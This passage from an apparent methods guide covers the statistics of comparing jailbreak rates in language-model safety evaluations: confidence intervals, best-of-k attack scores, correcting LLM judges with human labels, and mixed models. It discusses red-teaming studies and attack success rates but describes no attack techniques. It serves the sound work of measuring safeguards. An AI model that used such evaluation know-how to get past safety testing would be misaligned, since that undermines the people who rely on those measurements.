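The interval for the difference uses the distance from each rate to its Wilson limit instead of 1.96 standard errors, and combines the two distances by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example, the interval runs from −9.8 to +0.4 points. It narrowly includes zero, so the data do not rule out that the filter has no effect. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.12, which is the probability that a random split would put all four jailbreaks in the same arm.

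If every prompt runs in both arms, the two arms' errors are correlated. Under each square root, Newcombe's paired version subtracts $2\phi$ times the product of the two distances. Here $\phi$ is the correlation between a prompt's results in the two arms, reduced slightly for small samples. Suppose that, of 200 prompts with one output per arm, three succeed in both arms, nine succeed only without the filter and one succeeds only with it. The paired Newcombe interval runs from −7.9 to −0.8 points, and the normal one from −7.1 to −0.9. With several outputs per prompt, analysts can calculate the Wilson limits from each arm's effective sample size and use the correlation between the prompts' average rates in the two arms as $\phi$.

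Pairing doesn't help if one arm has no jailbreaks, since there is no correlation to exploit. In an exact paired test, only prompts whose result differs between the arms provide evidence. If four results differ, all for the better, the p-value is $2 \times 0.5^4$, or 0.125. As with paired templates and training runs, at least six must differ, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% level.

### Simulations of small evaluations

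Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, argue that normal intervals are unsuitable for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. (The central limit theorem, or CLT, is why averages of many independent results are roughly normal.) They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then measured the coverage of different intervals.

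Normal and bootstrap intervals were too narrow in the small datasets, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well. The paper plots coverage, which can also be calculated exactly for this simple set-up. The normal 95% interval covers the true rate 50% of the time with three questions and 77% with ten.

Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem in comparisons of two models, both with separate and with shared questions. They also simulated clusters of five related questions, where even clustered normal intervals were too narrow when there were few clusters. Their recommended replacements are:

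- For one rate, the Wilson interval or the Bayesian interval described above.
- For two separate samples, draw many values from each arm's Beta distribution, subtract them in pairs, and take the middle 95% of the differences.
- For shared questions, a Bayesian model that includes the correlation between the two models' results.
- For clustered questions, a hierarchical Bayesian model.

For the comparison of no jailbreaks with four, the second method gives a 97% probability that the filter lowers the rate, but its 95% interval still just includes zero, as Newcombe's does. Bowyer and colleagues mention Newcombe's interval as a better frequentist method. They did not test it because, they say, common software lacks it, although the Python library statsmodels does offer the unpaired version. They also did not test clustered standard errors with a small-sample correction and a t-distribution,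 so their results do not show that this approach fails.

The main simulations favour the Bayesian intervals because the true rates come from exactly the distribution those intervals assume, which guarantees correct average coverage. In further simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals for a single rate were sometimes too wide in small samples, but this soon disappeared as the samples grew. This failure is fairly mild, and the case against normal intervals does not depend on it.

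In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) introduces a software package for small evaluations and reports that a Bayesian method for paired yes-or-no results, apparently the one from Bowyer and colleagues, deteriorates beyond about 125 items. This conflicts with Bowyer and colleagues' claim that their replacements perform no worse than normal intervals in large samples. The method probably deteriorates because Bowyer and colleagues' program draws 10,000 sets of parameters at random and weights them by how well they fit the data. With more data, fewer draws fit well, so the interval depends on a handful of them. More draws or a better algorithm should fix this. Arawjo agrees that bootstrap intervals are unreliable in small samples.

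A few hundred outputs is not a safe minimum sample size when jailbreaks are rare. If the true rate is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 independent outputs has a 37% chance of containing no jailbreaks, the same as a sample of 100 when the rate is 1%. Whether a sample is large enough depends on how many jailbreaks it contains and how many different prompts they come from.

### Counting a prompt as jailbroken if any of k attempts succeeds

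Because attackers can try again, many papers count a prompt as jailbroken if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If the attempts on prompt $i$ are independent and each succeeds with probability $p_i$, this best-of-$k$ score is on average

$$s_i = 1 - (1-p_i)^k.$$

The best-of-k score rises steeply with k at first and then flattens. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that a prompt that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. They chose 392 because of a published comparison in which a method that scored 89% with the best of 392 outputs appeared to beat one that scored 31% with a single output.

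The average jailbreak rate does not determine the average score, because the score is not linear in $p_i$. Three sets of prompts with the same average rate have very different best-of-10 scores:

| Jailbreak probabilities | Average rate | Best-of-10 score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every prompt | 10% | 65% |
| 20% for half the prompts, 0% for the rest | 10% | 45% |
| 100% for a tenth of the prompts, 0% for the rest | 10% | 10% |

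An intervention can therefore change the best-of-k score without changing the average rate. Chouldechova and colleagues observed this when they raised the sampling temperature of two Llama 2 models on 100 prompts. The share of single outputs that were jailbreaks stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 score rose. Many prompts that had almost no chance of success gained a small chance, while many others became less likely to succeed. Conversely, if an intervention lowers the jailbreak probability of every prompt from 50% to 20%, the average rate falls by 30 percentage points, but the best-of-10 score falls only from 99.9% to 89%.

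Sampling exactly $k$ outputs per prompt gives a valid but noisy score, because each prompt counts as either 0 or 1. With $m$ outputs, of which $c$ are jailbreaks and $m \ge k$, a better estimate is

$$\hat s_i = 1 - \binom{m-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{m}{k}.$$

This is the share of possible sets of $k$ outputs that contain at least one jailbreak. It is unbiased because each set is a sample of $k$ independent attempts. With two jailbreaks in 20 outputs, the estimated best-of-10 score is 76%. No unbiased estimator exists if $m$ is smaller than $k$, so an analyst who wants a best-of-100 score from ten outputs per prompt must assume something about how jailbreak probabilities vary between prompts.

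It is tempting to put the observed rate $c/m$ into the formula for $s_i$, but this gives only 65% in the same example. Resampling the attempts with replacement, as the bootstrap does, gives the same 65% on average, because a resampled set of ten can contain the same refusal several times. This lowers the estimate on average whenever $k$ is at least two and the prompt sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. For a prompt with a true jailbreak probability of 10% and a true best-of-10 score of 65.1%, the average estimates are:

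| Outputs sampled | Average score when resampling attempts | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.4% | −15.7 |
| 20 | 56.8% | −8.3 |
| 100 | 63.4% | −1.7 |

The bias does not cancel between arms, because it depends on the jailbreak probability. Suppose an intervention lowers that probability from 10% to 2%. The best-of-10 score then falls by 46.8 points, but resampling 20 attempts per arm gives an average estimate of 41.9 points. Adding more prompts narrows the interval but does not remove the bias.

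The unbiased estimate avoids this and needs no new standard error formula. The analyst calculates $\hat s_i$ for each prompt in each arm, takes the difference, and calculates the standard error from the spread of the differences, as for ordinary jailbreak rates. A bootstrap should resample whole prompts and keep all their outputs. None of this applies if each attempt builds on the result of the previous one, because the attempts are then not independent. The whole sequence of $k$ attempts is then one observation, and only repeating the sequence can show how much its result varies.

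### What happens when the judge makes mistakes

All these methods take the labels as correct. A judge's sensitivity is the share of true jailbreaks that it labels as jailbreaks, and its specificity is the share of other outputs that it correctly labels as not being jailbreaks. If the true jailbreak rate is $\alpha$, the expected observed rate is

$$\text{sensitivity} \times \alpha + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1-\alpha).$$

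Suppose an intervention lowers the true rate from 20% to 10%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90%:

| Specificity, control | Specificity, treated | Observed rate, control | Observed rate, treated | Observed effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 22% | 13.5% | −8.5 |
| 95% | 90% | 22% | 18% | −4.0 |

When the judge has the same error rates in both arms, the observed effect is the true effect multiplied by Youden's $J$, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one (here 0.85). If the judge is better than chance, the observed effect is smaller than the true effect but has the same sign. In the second row, the judge has a higher false positive rate in the treated arm, so the observed benefit is less than half the true benefit. If the intervention had no effect, leaving the true rate at 20%, the same drop in specificity would raise the observed rate from 22% to 26%.

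A standard error cannot correct for a judge's mislabelling, because repeating the study with the same judge would reproduce the error. Using several judges reduces the variation from the choice of judge, but they may share a mistake. Messing notes that establishing whether judges are correct requires external labels.

A judge's error rates can differ between the arms when the intervention changes the style of the outputs. For example, a system prompt may replace short refusals with long explanations of why a request is dangerous, and a judge may score some of these as compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which two judges often mistook one model's unusual safe responses for harmful ones but rarely made this error with other models. In the same work, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge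 gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order of the two models.

### When two jailbreak rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues state two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two targets are worth comparing. Comparing a best-of-392 score with a single-output rate fails this condition even with perfect data. The second, measurement validity, requires that the observed rates accurately measure those targets, which depends on the prompts as well as the judge. They examined the ten prompts about political activities in a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts. A compliant answer to only one of the ten would clearly violate the policy on which the category was based. Seven were borderline and two were harmless.

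The second condition can fail even when the judge is equally accurate in both arms. In one of their examples, two systems both have a true jailbreak rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of outputs correctly for each. Its errors are mostly missed jailbreaks for one system and false alarms for the other, so the expected observed rates are 46% and 60%.

An engineer who runs the same prompts under two system prompts meets the first condition almost automatically, as long as both arms use the same number of attempts and the same sampling settings. The weak point of such a study is the judge's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting these rates separately for each system, here each arm.

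### Correcting the rates with human labels

If people label a random sample of outputs, the analyst can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and solve the formula above for the true rate:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\hat p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

This correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is also the one in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). In the second row of the table, it turns 22% and 18% back into 20% and 10% if each arm has its own error rates. With independent outputs and a separate labelled sample, its variance is approximately

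$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\alpha^2\,q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}\right],$$

where $q_1$ is the sensitivity, $q_0$ the specificity, $p$ the observed rate on $n$ outputs, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ the numbers of true jailbreaks and other outputs in the labelled sample. The last two terms come from having estimated the error rates. The factor $1/J^2$ makes the correction very unstable with a poor judge.

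A second method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels. Its estimate is

$$\hat\alpha = \bar y_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{labelled}}),$$

where $\bar y_{\text{human}}$ is the jailbreak rate that people found in the labelled sample, $\hat p_{\text{labelled}}$ is the judge's rate on that sample, and $\hat p$ is its rate on the remaining outputs. The judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both sets, so they cancel on average in the difference. The version known as PPI++ chooses the weight $\lambda$ that gives the smallest variance. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, leaving the human labels to determine the estimate.

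Suppose the judge labels 1,000 independent outputs in each arm, and both people and the judge label a further 200. With the error rates in the second row of the table, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Expected effect (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels only | −4 | 1.8 |
| Human labels only | −10 | 3.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | −10 | 3.9 |
| PPI++ | −10 | 2.6 |

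The only biased estimate has the smallest standard error. Rogan–Gladen does slightly worse here than human labels alone, because a sample of 200 gives only rough estimates of the judge's error rates. PPI++ combines the human labels with the judge's, and its standard error is about a quarter smaller than with human labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would require nearly twice as many human labels. If the outputs share prompts or templates, these standard errors need the same clustering as uncorrected ones. The human labels must also come from a random sample of each arm, not from outputs picked because they looked doubtful.

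Labelling outputs in only one arm would halve the labelling work, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one arm's error rates to both can bias the comparison. If the analyst applies the control arm's error rates to both arms in the example, the corrected treated rate is 15.3% and the effect is −4.7 points, hardly better than no correction. The bias grows in proportion to $1/J$. In Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction could be further from the truth than the uncorrected comparison. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, one judge had a $J$ of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, and sharing the correction between the models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

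Fiedler recommends checking whether $J$ differs between the systems before using the same correction for them, but finding no difference is only weak evidence that $J$ is the same. With 200 human labels per arm, the fall in specificity from 95% to 90% would be statistically significant in fewer than half of studies.

Judge scores need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo finds that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive from uncorrected scores is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". A consistent judge with a small bias towards one arm would cause this problem, because it gives narrow intervals around a slightly wrong value. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that the squared correlation between the judge's and people's labels should be at least 0.4 for the judge to be worth using. In the example, it is 0.67 in the control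 arm and 0.39 in the treated arm.

### Judge errors in best-of-k scores and rare events

Taking the best of many attempts increases false positives. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that, if errors are independent, a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would count 39.5% of prompts as jailbroken after 50 attempts, even if no attempt succeeded.

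Their October 2026 experiment shows how much judges can disagree. They sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 100 times each and judged each request by its best output. The success rate was 100% with a judge that looks for refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier, and 50% with a Qwen3 model following a written scoring guide. An informal manual review put it at about 42%. Sampling error does not explain the gap between 100% and 50%, since the Wilson intervals for those rates with 50 requests are 93% to 100% and 37% to 63%. Some of the outputs without refusal phrases were incoherent.

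Part of the gap comes from how outputs were selected, rather than from different verdicts on the same texts. The phrase judge counted a request as a success if any output passed, while a separate scoring model chose which output the classifier scored. The paper leaves some doubt about which outputs each judge received. The experiment therefore compares whole scoring procedures, as readers do when they compare attack success rates between papers.

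When jailbreaks are rare, even a good judge produces mostly false alarms. With a true rate of 0.1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the judge flags about 109 of 10,000 outputs, of which only nine are jailbreaks. People can check all 109 in an afternoon, which removes the false alarms without any statistical correction. Missed jailbreaks are harder to deal with because they are among the 9,891 unflagged outputs. If people confirm no jailbreaks and the sensitivity is 90%, the upper limit for the true rate rises by a ninth, for example from 0.3% to 0.33%. But researchers usually estimate sensitivity from jailbreaks in the control arm or in older models, and the few that get past a new filter may be the ones that the judge also misses.

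## Mixed and Bayesian models as an alternative

Robust standard errors measure how much the observed rates vary. A mixed model instead assigns every output a probability of being a jailbreak, allows that probability to differ between prompts, and estimates the average effect and the differences between prompts together. Jailbreak researchers increasingly use such models, but many leave out the term that lets the effect vary between prompts, which makes the standard error too small for claims about new prompts.

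### Log-odds and percentage points

A linear model can predict probabilities below 0% or above 100%. Logistic regression avoids this by modelling the log-odds of a jailbreak, $\log[p/(1-p)]$, which can take any value. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50% and log-odds of −3 to about 5%. An intervention that shifts the log-odds by −1 multiplies the odds by 0.37, but the change in percentage points depends on the starting rate:

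| Jailbreak rate without the intervention | Rate after a shift of −1 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.5% | −7.5 |
| 50% | 27% | −23 |
| 20% | 8.4% | −11.6 |
| 5% | 1.9% | −3.1 |

An effect that is constant in log-odds therefore varies across prompts when measured in percentage points, and vice versa. A fall of 4 percentage points is a shift of −0.16 in log-odds for a prompt that starts at 50% and −1.65 for one that starts at 5%.

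*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which includes safety benchmarks, reports its effects on binary outcomes as odds ratios, the factors by which the odds change. Readers easily mistake an odds ratio of 0.37 for 63% fewer jailbreaks. That is nearly right if the jailbreak rate without the intervention is 5%, but if the rate is 50%, the intervention prevents only 46% of jailbreaks. A company that wants to know how many jailbreaks an intervention prevents needs the difference in rates.

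### A random treatment effect for each prompt

The generalized linear mixed model for jailbreak data is a logistic regression in which prompts have their own coefficients. With $t=1$ in the treated arm and $t=0$ in the control arm, it is

$$\log\frac{p_i(t)}{1-p_i(t)} = \beta_0 + u_i + (\beta_1 + v_i)\,t.$$

The random intercept $u_i$ describes how much easier or harder prompt $i$ is than average without the intervention. The random treatment effect $v_i$, often called a random slope, is the difference between the effect on that prompt and the average effect $\beta_1$. Analysts usually assume that both come from normal distributions centred on zero, and they estimate the standard deviations and correlation from the data.

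If prompts share templates, the analyst adds a random intercept and a random treatment effect for each template. Each training run needs only a random intercept, because it belongs to one arm and the analyst cannot estimate a treatment effect from it alone. If several methods start from the same base models, each base model can have a random treatment effect.

The differences between prompts can be large. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a mixed model to jailbreak attempts on several language models and found a standard deviation of 1.92 in log-odds between prompts and 0.66 between participants. If an average prompt succeeds half the time, a prompt one standard deviation above average succeeds 87% of the time, and a prompt one standard deviation below average succeeds 13% of the time.

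That model has random intercepts but no random treatment effects. The same is true of the models in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* and *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a study of attack success with 363 prompts and 18 raters. Leaving out $v_i$ means assuming that the treatment shifts the log-odds of every prompt by the same amount.

Consider again the 100 prompts of which half fall from 60% to 20% and half stay at 10%. The true shifts are −1.79 and 0. With many outputs per prompt, a model with only random intercepts estimates a common shift of about −1.3. It describes the first half as falling from 55% to 25% and the second half as falling from 15% to 5%, although the intervention does nothing for the second half. Its standard error is also wrong for a claim about new prompts:

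| Outputs per prompt and arm | Standard error from the random-intercept model | Actual standard deviation over new sets of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The values are approximate and in log-odds. The reported standard error shrinks towards zero because, if all prompts respond alike, more outputs from the same prompts are as informative as more prompts. With 100 outputs, only about 62% of nominal 95% intervals cover the value that the model would estimate from unlimited prompts.

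*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, with several review comments per paper. When it compared the correctness of the best human reviewer's comments with GPT-5.2's, a paired analysis of averages per paper gave p = 0.046, and a logistic model with a random intercept for each paper gave p < 0.001. The study attributes the smaller p-value to greater statistical power, but it could also arise because the model doesn't allow the gap between the reviewers to vary from paper to paper.

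In a linear mixed model, if every prompt has one output in each arm, a random intercept for each prompt is enough, and the standard error equals the one calculated from the spread of the paired differences. With ten outputs per prompt in each arm, a model with only a random intercept gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points in the example instead of the correct 2.6. Adding a random treatment effect for each prompt corrects this.

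A mixed model's random intercepts must be assigned to the right unit. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. A random intercept for each of the 14 subjects gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models, because it did not account for both having answered the same questions. Adding a random intercept for each question lowered the standard error to 1.30 points, close to the 1.28 from paired differences.

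A model may need a random treatment effect even if including it barely improves predictions. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026), a paper on multicentre medical studies, reports that random intercepts achieved most of the gain in prediction and random slopes added less, especially when effects varied little. Neither kind of model can predict how the effect in a new centre will differ from the average, but the standard error of the average effect must still account for that variation.

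### From the fitted model to a difference in rates

Converting an arm's average log-odds into a probability does not generally give that arm's average jailbreak rate. In the example, the average log-odds are −0.90 without the intervention and −1.79 with it, which correspond to 29% and 14%. These figures differ by 15 percentage points, but the average jailbreak rate falls by 20 points. The converted figures are the jailbreak rates for a prompt with average log-odds, and no prompt in the example is close to that average.

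The gap between the effect on an average prompt and the effect on the average rate grows as prompts vary more. With a standard deviation of 1.92 between prompts, as in the red-teaming data, a shift of −1 in log-odds lowers an average prompt from 50% to 27%, but the average rate only from 50% to 35%. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* reports probabilities as "estimated marginal means". Common software calculates these means for a prompt with random effects of zero unless the user asks for an adjustment, so readers need to know whether a paper made that adjustment.

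To get an interval for the generalized effect in percentage points, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Draw one plausible set of values for all the parameters, including the standard deviations and the correlation. In a Bayesian analysis this is a draw from the posterior distribution, which combines the data with prior assumptions. Otherwise the analyst can refit the model to a random resample of whole prompts.
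2. Simulate many new prompts from the random-effect distributions, calculate both jailbreak probabilities for each, and average them within each arm.
3. Subtract the control average from the treated average.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

For the benchmark effect, step 2 uses the estimated effects of the prompts in the study instead of simulated new ones. The only remaining uncertainty is then about each prompt's own probabilities, as in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

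The result depends on the assumed shape of the distributions. The example has two kinds of prompts, which a normal distribution describes badly, so even with unlimited data, step 2 would give a fall of 18.7 points instead of 20. Averaging the fitted probabilities of the actual prompts avoids most of this error. A more flexible distribution also helps. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a mixture of several Beta distributions for the success rates of a single system, and reports that estimates from five trials per task closely follow a reference based on 80 trials.

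### NIST's comparison of intervals

The work by Keller and colleagues at NIST is the most direct comparison of mixed models with simpler methods on AI benchmarks. They evaluated 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). The alternatives were a simple average with its textbook standard error and a "regression-free" method that averages several trials per question and treats the two targets separately. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST describes the 95% intervals as follows:

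| Method | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Regression-free | Valid | Valid and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not compared | Narrowest, with extra assumptions |

The accuracy estimates were similar. Keller and colleagues also used simulated data and concluded that a well-specified mixed model correctly estimates generalized accuracy, with more efficient intervals.

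The gain from a mixed model may be smaller for safety interventions. NIST's comparison covers single accuracy scores, but when two arms are compared, pairing already removes most differences in prompt difficulty. In a balanced linear model with a random treatment effect, a mixed model offers no gain over paired differences, so any gain must come from assumptions about the shape of the distributions or from pooling data across language models.

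A second advantage that NIST reports is a fuller description of the results. On two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a group of language models scored about 83% on average. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, than on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Performance differed more between questions on the penguin task. A safety team could in the same way learn whether an intervention helps a little on most prompts or a lot on a few. (The logistic form isn't always essential for such a description. On MMLU, another knowledge test, Messing found that differences between questions were the largest component with both a linear and a logistic model, at 72.2% and 71.4%.)

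### HiBayES and small samples

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute introduce a software package that applies a Bayesian version of this approach to evaluations with nested data, such as repeated attempts within tasks and tasks within subject areas. Their models use partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly when the group has little data. They argue that this gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 observations per group, where methods that rely on normal approximations become unreliable.

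Their small-sample example is GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Four language models attempted the tasks, with about ten attempts per task, and two of the models ran at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. A beta-binomial model gives each combination of task, language model and reasoning level its own success rate. It predicted the data better than an otherwise identical binomial model, in which a task's random effect is the same for all language models and reasoning levels. Under the beta-binomial model, more reasoning helped o3-mini at all levels of difficulty and o1 on easy and medium tasks.

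The beta-binomial model did better because its additional variation allows the effect of reasoning effort to differ between tasks, much like a random treatment effect. This reason also applies to safety interventions. However, the example has few attempts per task but 11,650 in total, so it does not show how the method performs with few tasks.

Two other examples come from conventional benchmarks. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The textbook 95% interval for coding runs from 44.2% to 49.8%, almost the same as HiBayES's interval of 44% to 49%, and both methods give 83% to 85% for reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that plain standard errors are too narrow, but they plot them next to HiBayES's 95% intervals, and one standard error on either side covers the truth only about 68% of the time.

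The second compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. HiBayES found differences similar to those from t-tests. Neither analysis used the fact that both models answered the same questions.

Luettgau and colleagues judge whether two systems differ by whether their 95% intervals overlap. This is too strict for detecting differences, because when two independent estimates have equal standard errors and their intervals just touch, the difference has a p-value of about 0.006. They also treat the systems as equivalent when one interval lies entirely inside the other, which can happen because one estimate is very imprecise. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself, as in the four steps above. A claim of equivalence also requires stating the largest difference that would count as negligible.

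The priors in the examples suit benchmarks with moderate success rates. One is a normal distribution for the overall log-odds with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of the probability on rates between 12% and 88%. If an analyst used this prior for a single jailbreak rate and saw no jailbreaks in 1,000 independent outputs, the most probable log-odds would correspond to a rate of 0.5%, which is above the 0.3% upper limit from the rule of three. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what data the priors imply before the analysis, and this check would reveal the problem.

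### Few groups and wrong assumptions

A mixed model has to estimate how much effects vary between groups, which is difficult with few groups. Maximum likelihood can estimate this variance as zero even when effects differ. Mandujano Reyes encountered such a "singular fit" with weakly clustered yes-or-no data, and the analysis treated all outputs as independent without any obvious sign of failure. In a study of templates, a singular fit would give a small standard error that is appropriate only for claims about the tested templates.

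Bayesian models avoid estimating the standard deviation between groups as exactly zero, but with few groups the prior strongly influences the answer. In HiBayES's first example, the prior for the standard deviation between subject areas puts 95% of the probability below 0.2 in log-odds, but the two observed areas differ by 1.8. With only two areas, the data cannot fully correct this prior, so an interval for new areas would be too narrow. Robust methods with few-cluster corrections instead give very wide intervals when there are few groups.

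Wrong assumptions about which prompts belong together can matter as much. In Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, a Bayesian model groups prompts by the similarity of their text and assigns every prompt in a group the same success probability. They tested it on two small language models with four sets of attack prompts, 25 times per combination. For one language model and one set of attacks, the estimated success rate depended heavily on the assumed structure:

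| Assumed structure | Estimated success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts share one rate | 31% | 31% to 31% |
| No model, textbook interval | 31% | 22% to 40% |
| Groups from a neural text embedding | 26% | 24% to 28% |
| Groups from word frequencies | 25% | 25% to 26% |
| Groups labelled by people | 20% | 20% to 20% |

The intervals from the grouped models are narrow because they describe only the groups in the study. The estimates differ partly because each group counts equally, however many prompts it contains. Llewellyn and colleagues report that their model predicted held-out data better than the ungrouped alternatives. This supports the grouping but doesn't make the narrow intervals valid for new kinds of attack.

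Robust estimators are less exposed to such errors because they do not assume a distribution of effects or a constant correlation within groups, and they estimate the difference in average rates directly. But the analyst still has to cluster at the right level.

### When the choice matters

Mixed models and cluster-robust analyses give nearly the same answer when there are many unrelated prompts with equal numbers of outputs, jailbreak rates are well away from 0% and 100%, and the mixed model includes the random treatment effect. They can agree even when there are few groups. For the 12 equal templates in the earlier example, a linear mixed model and the cluster-robust analysis both give a standard error of 4.9 points with 11 degrees of freedom.

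A mixed model and a simple average over prompts give different estimates when groups differ in size. In the variant where one template supplies half of the 660 prompts, the average fall over prompts is 26.4 points, with a CR2 standard error of 10.1. A mixed model gives the large template only slightly more weight than each of the others, because additional prompts from one template provide no information about other templates. With the variances from the original example, it estimates a fall of 15.6 points with a standard error of 5.1. This estimate is more precise, but it is roughly an estimate of the average over templates, so the smaller standard error is no advantage if the company wants the average over prompts.

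Mixed models are most useful when data are sparse or have a complicated structure. In a study with prompts, raters and several language models, one mixed model can estimate all their effects, and partial pooling gives better estimates for individual templates than their raw rates. If one arm has no jailbreaks, ordinary logistic regression fails because the estimated log-odds for that arm go to minus infinity. A Bayesian model still gives a finite estimate, but it depends on the prior.

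For the main claim about an average effect, paired differences with appropriate clustering are usually safer because they are easier to check and don't require a model to converge. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends random slopes where conditions vary within items or sessions, unless convergence problems require a simpler model. For a claim about new prompts, however, dropping the random treatment effect removes variation that the standard error should include. If the model with that effect does not converge, the analyst should return to the paired differences.

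## Reporting the result and checking someone else's

Analysts can calculate several standard errors from the same labels, and a reader who sees only "±2" cannot tell which one it is. A useful report gives enough detail for readers to identify the calculation and judge whether it fits the claim.

### From design and target to standard error

| Design | Claim is about | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | If units are few |
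|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt goes to one arm | These prompts or new ones | Neyman's estimator (HC2) | Welch's formula | Newcombe's interval or Fisher's exact test |
| Every prompt runs in both arms | New prompts | Spread of the differences, one per prompt | Prompts minus 1 | Sign-reversal test on the differences |
| Every prompt runs in both arms | These prompts | Disagreement between repeated outputs | Many, so 1.96 will do | With one output per prompt and arm, the spread of the differences |
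| The same, with shared templates | New templates | CR2, clustered by template | Bell and McCaffrey's formula | Wild cluster bootstrap; below six templates, a narrower claim |
| The same, with shared templates | New prompts in these templates | Spread of the differences within each template | Prompts minus templates | A claim about these prompts only |
| Whole users or templates go to one arm | These users or templates, or new ones | CR2, clustered by user or template | Bell and McCaffrey's formula | Permutation test on whole users or templates |
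| Several training runs per arm | The training method | Neyman's estimator on one rate per run | Welch's formula | Permutation test, with at least four runs per arm |
| Both methods applied to each base model | The training method on other base models | Spread of the differences, one per base model | Base models minus 1 | Sign-reversal test, with at least six base models |

Several rows of the table can apply to the same data, so the analyst has to decide what to claim before choosing one. If the claim is about how a training method performs on new prompts, the standard error must also include the variance from the choice of prompts. With only one training run per arm, none of the standard errors in the table can support a claim about the method. If one arm has only a handful of jailbreaks, intervals built from Wilson limits are safer than any of these standard errors.

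### What the report should state

- The target, meaning the prompts and models that the claim covers. In the earlier example with 12 templates, the standard error was 2.0 points for these templates and 4.9 for new ones.
- The unit of assignment, or the fact that every prompt ran in both arms. Readers need this to work out which observations are independent.
- The numbers of prompts, groups, training runs and outputs per prompt, for each arm. A total of 10,000 outputs can come from 1,000 prompts or from ten.
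- The estimator by name and version, with its degrees of freedom. When one template supplied half the prompts, "cluster-robust" could mean anything from 7.5 points (CR0) to 14.0 (CR3).
- The level of clustering, with a reason that comes from the design.
- The difference between the arms with its own interval. Readers cannot calculate this from the intervals of the two rates if the arms share prompts.
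- The effect in each category, or an estimate of how much it varies. An average improvement can include a template on which the model got worse.
- What the interval leaves out, such as judge errors or variation between training runs.

Some of these items apply to any evaluation. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for AI systems that do research, recommends stating the intended claim, the version of the data, the scoring method, and the unit over which the scores are averaged.

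*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports nearly everything on the list for its attack success rates. It resamples prompts separately within each benchmark and, on one benchmark, within each of six attack methods, so readers can tell that the intervals apply only to these benchmarks and attack methods. It also says that the intervals leave out judge noise, variation between training seeds, and randomness in which outputs entered its worst-of-$k$ scores.

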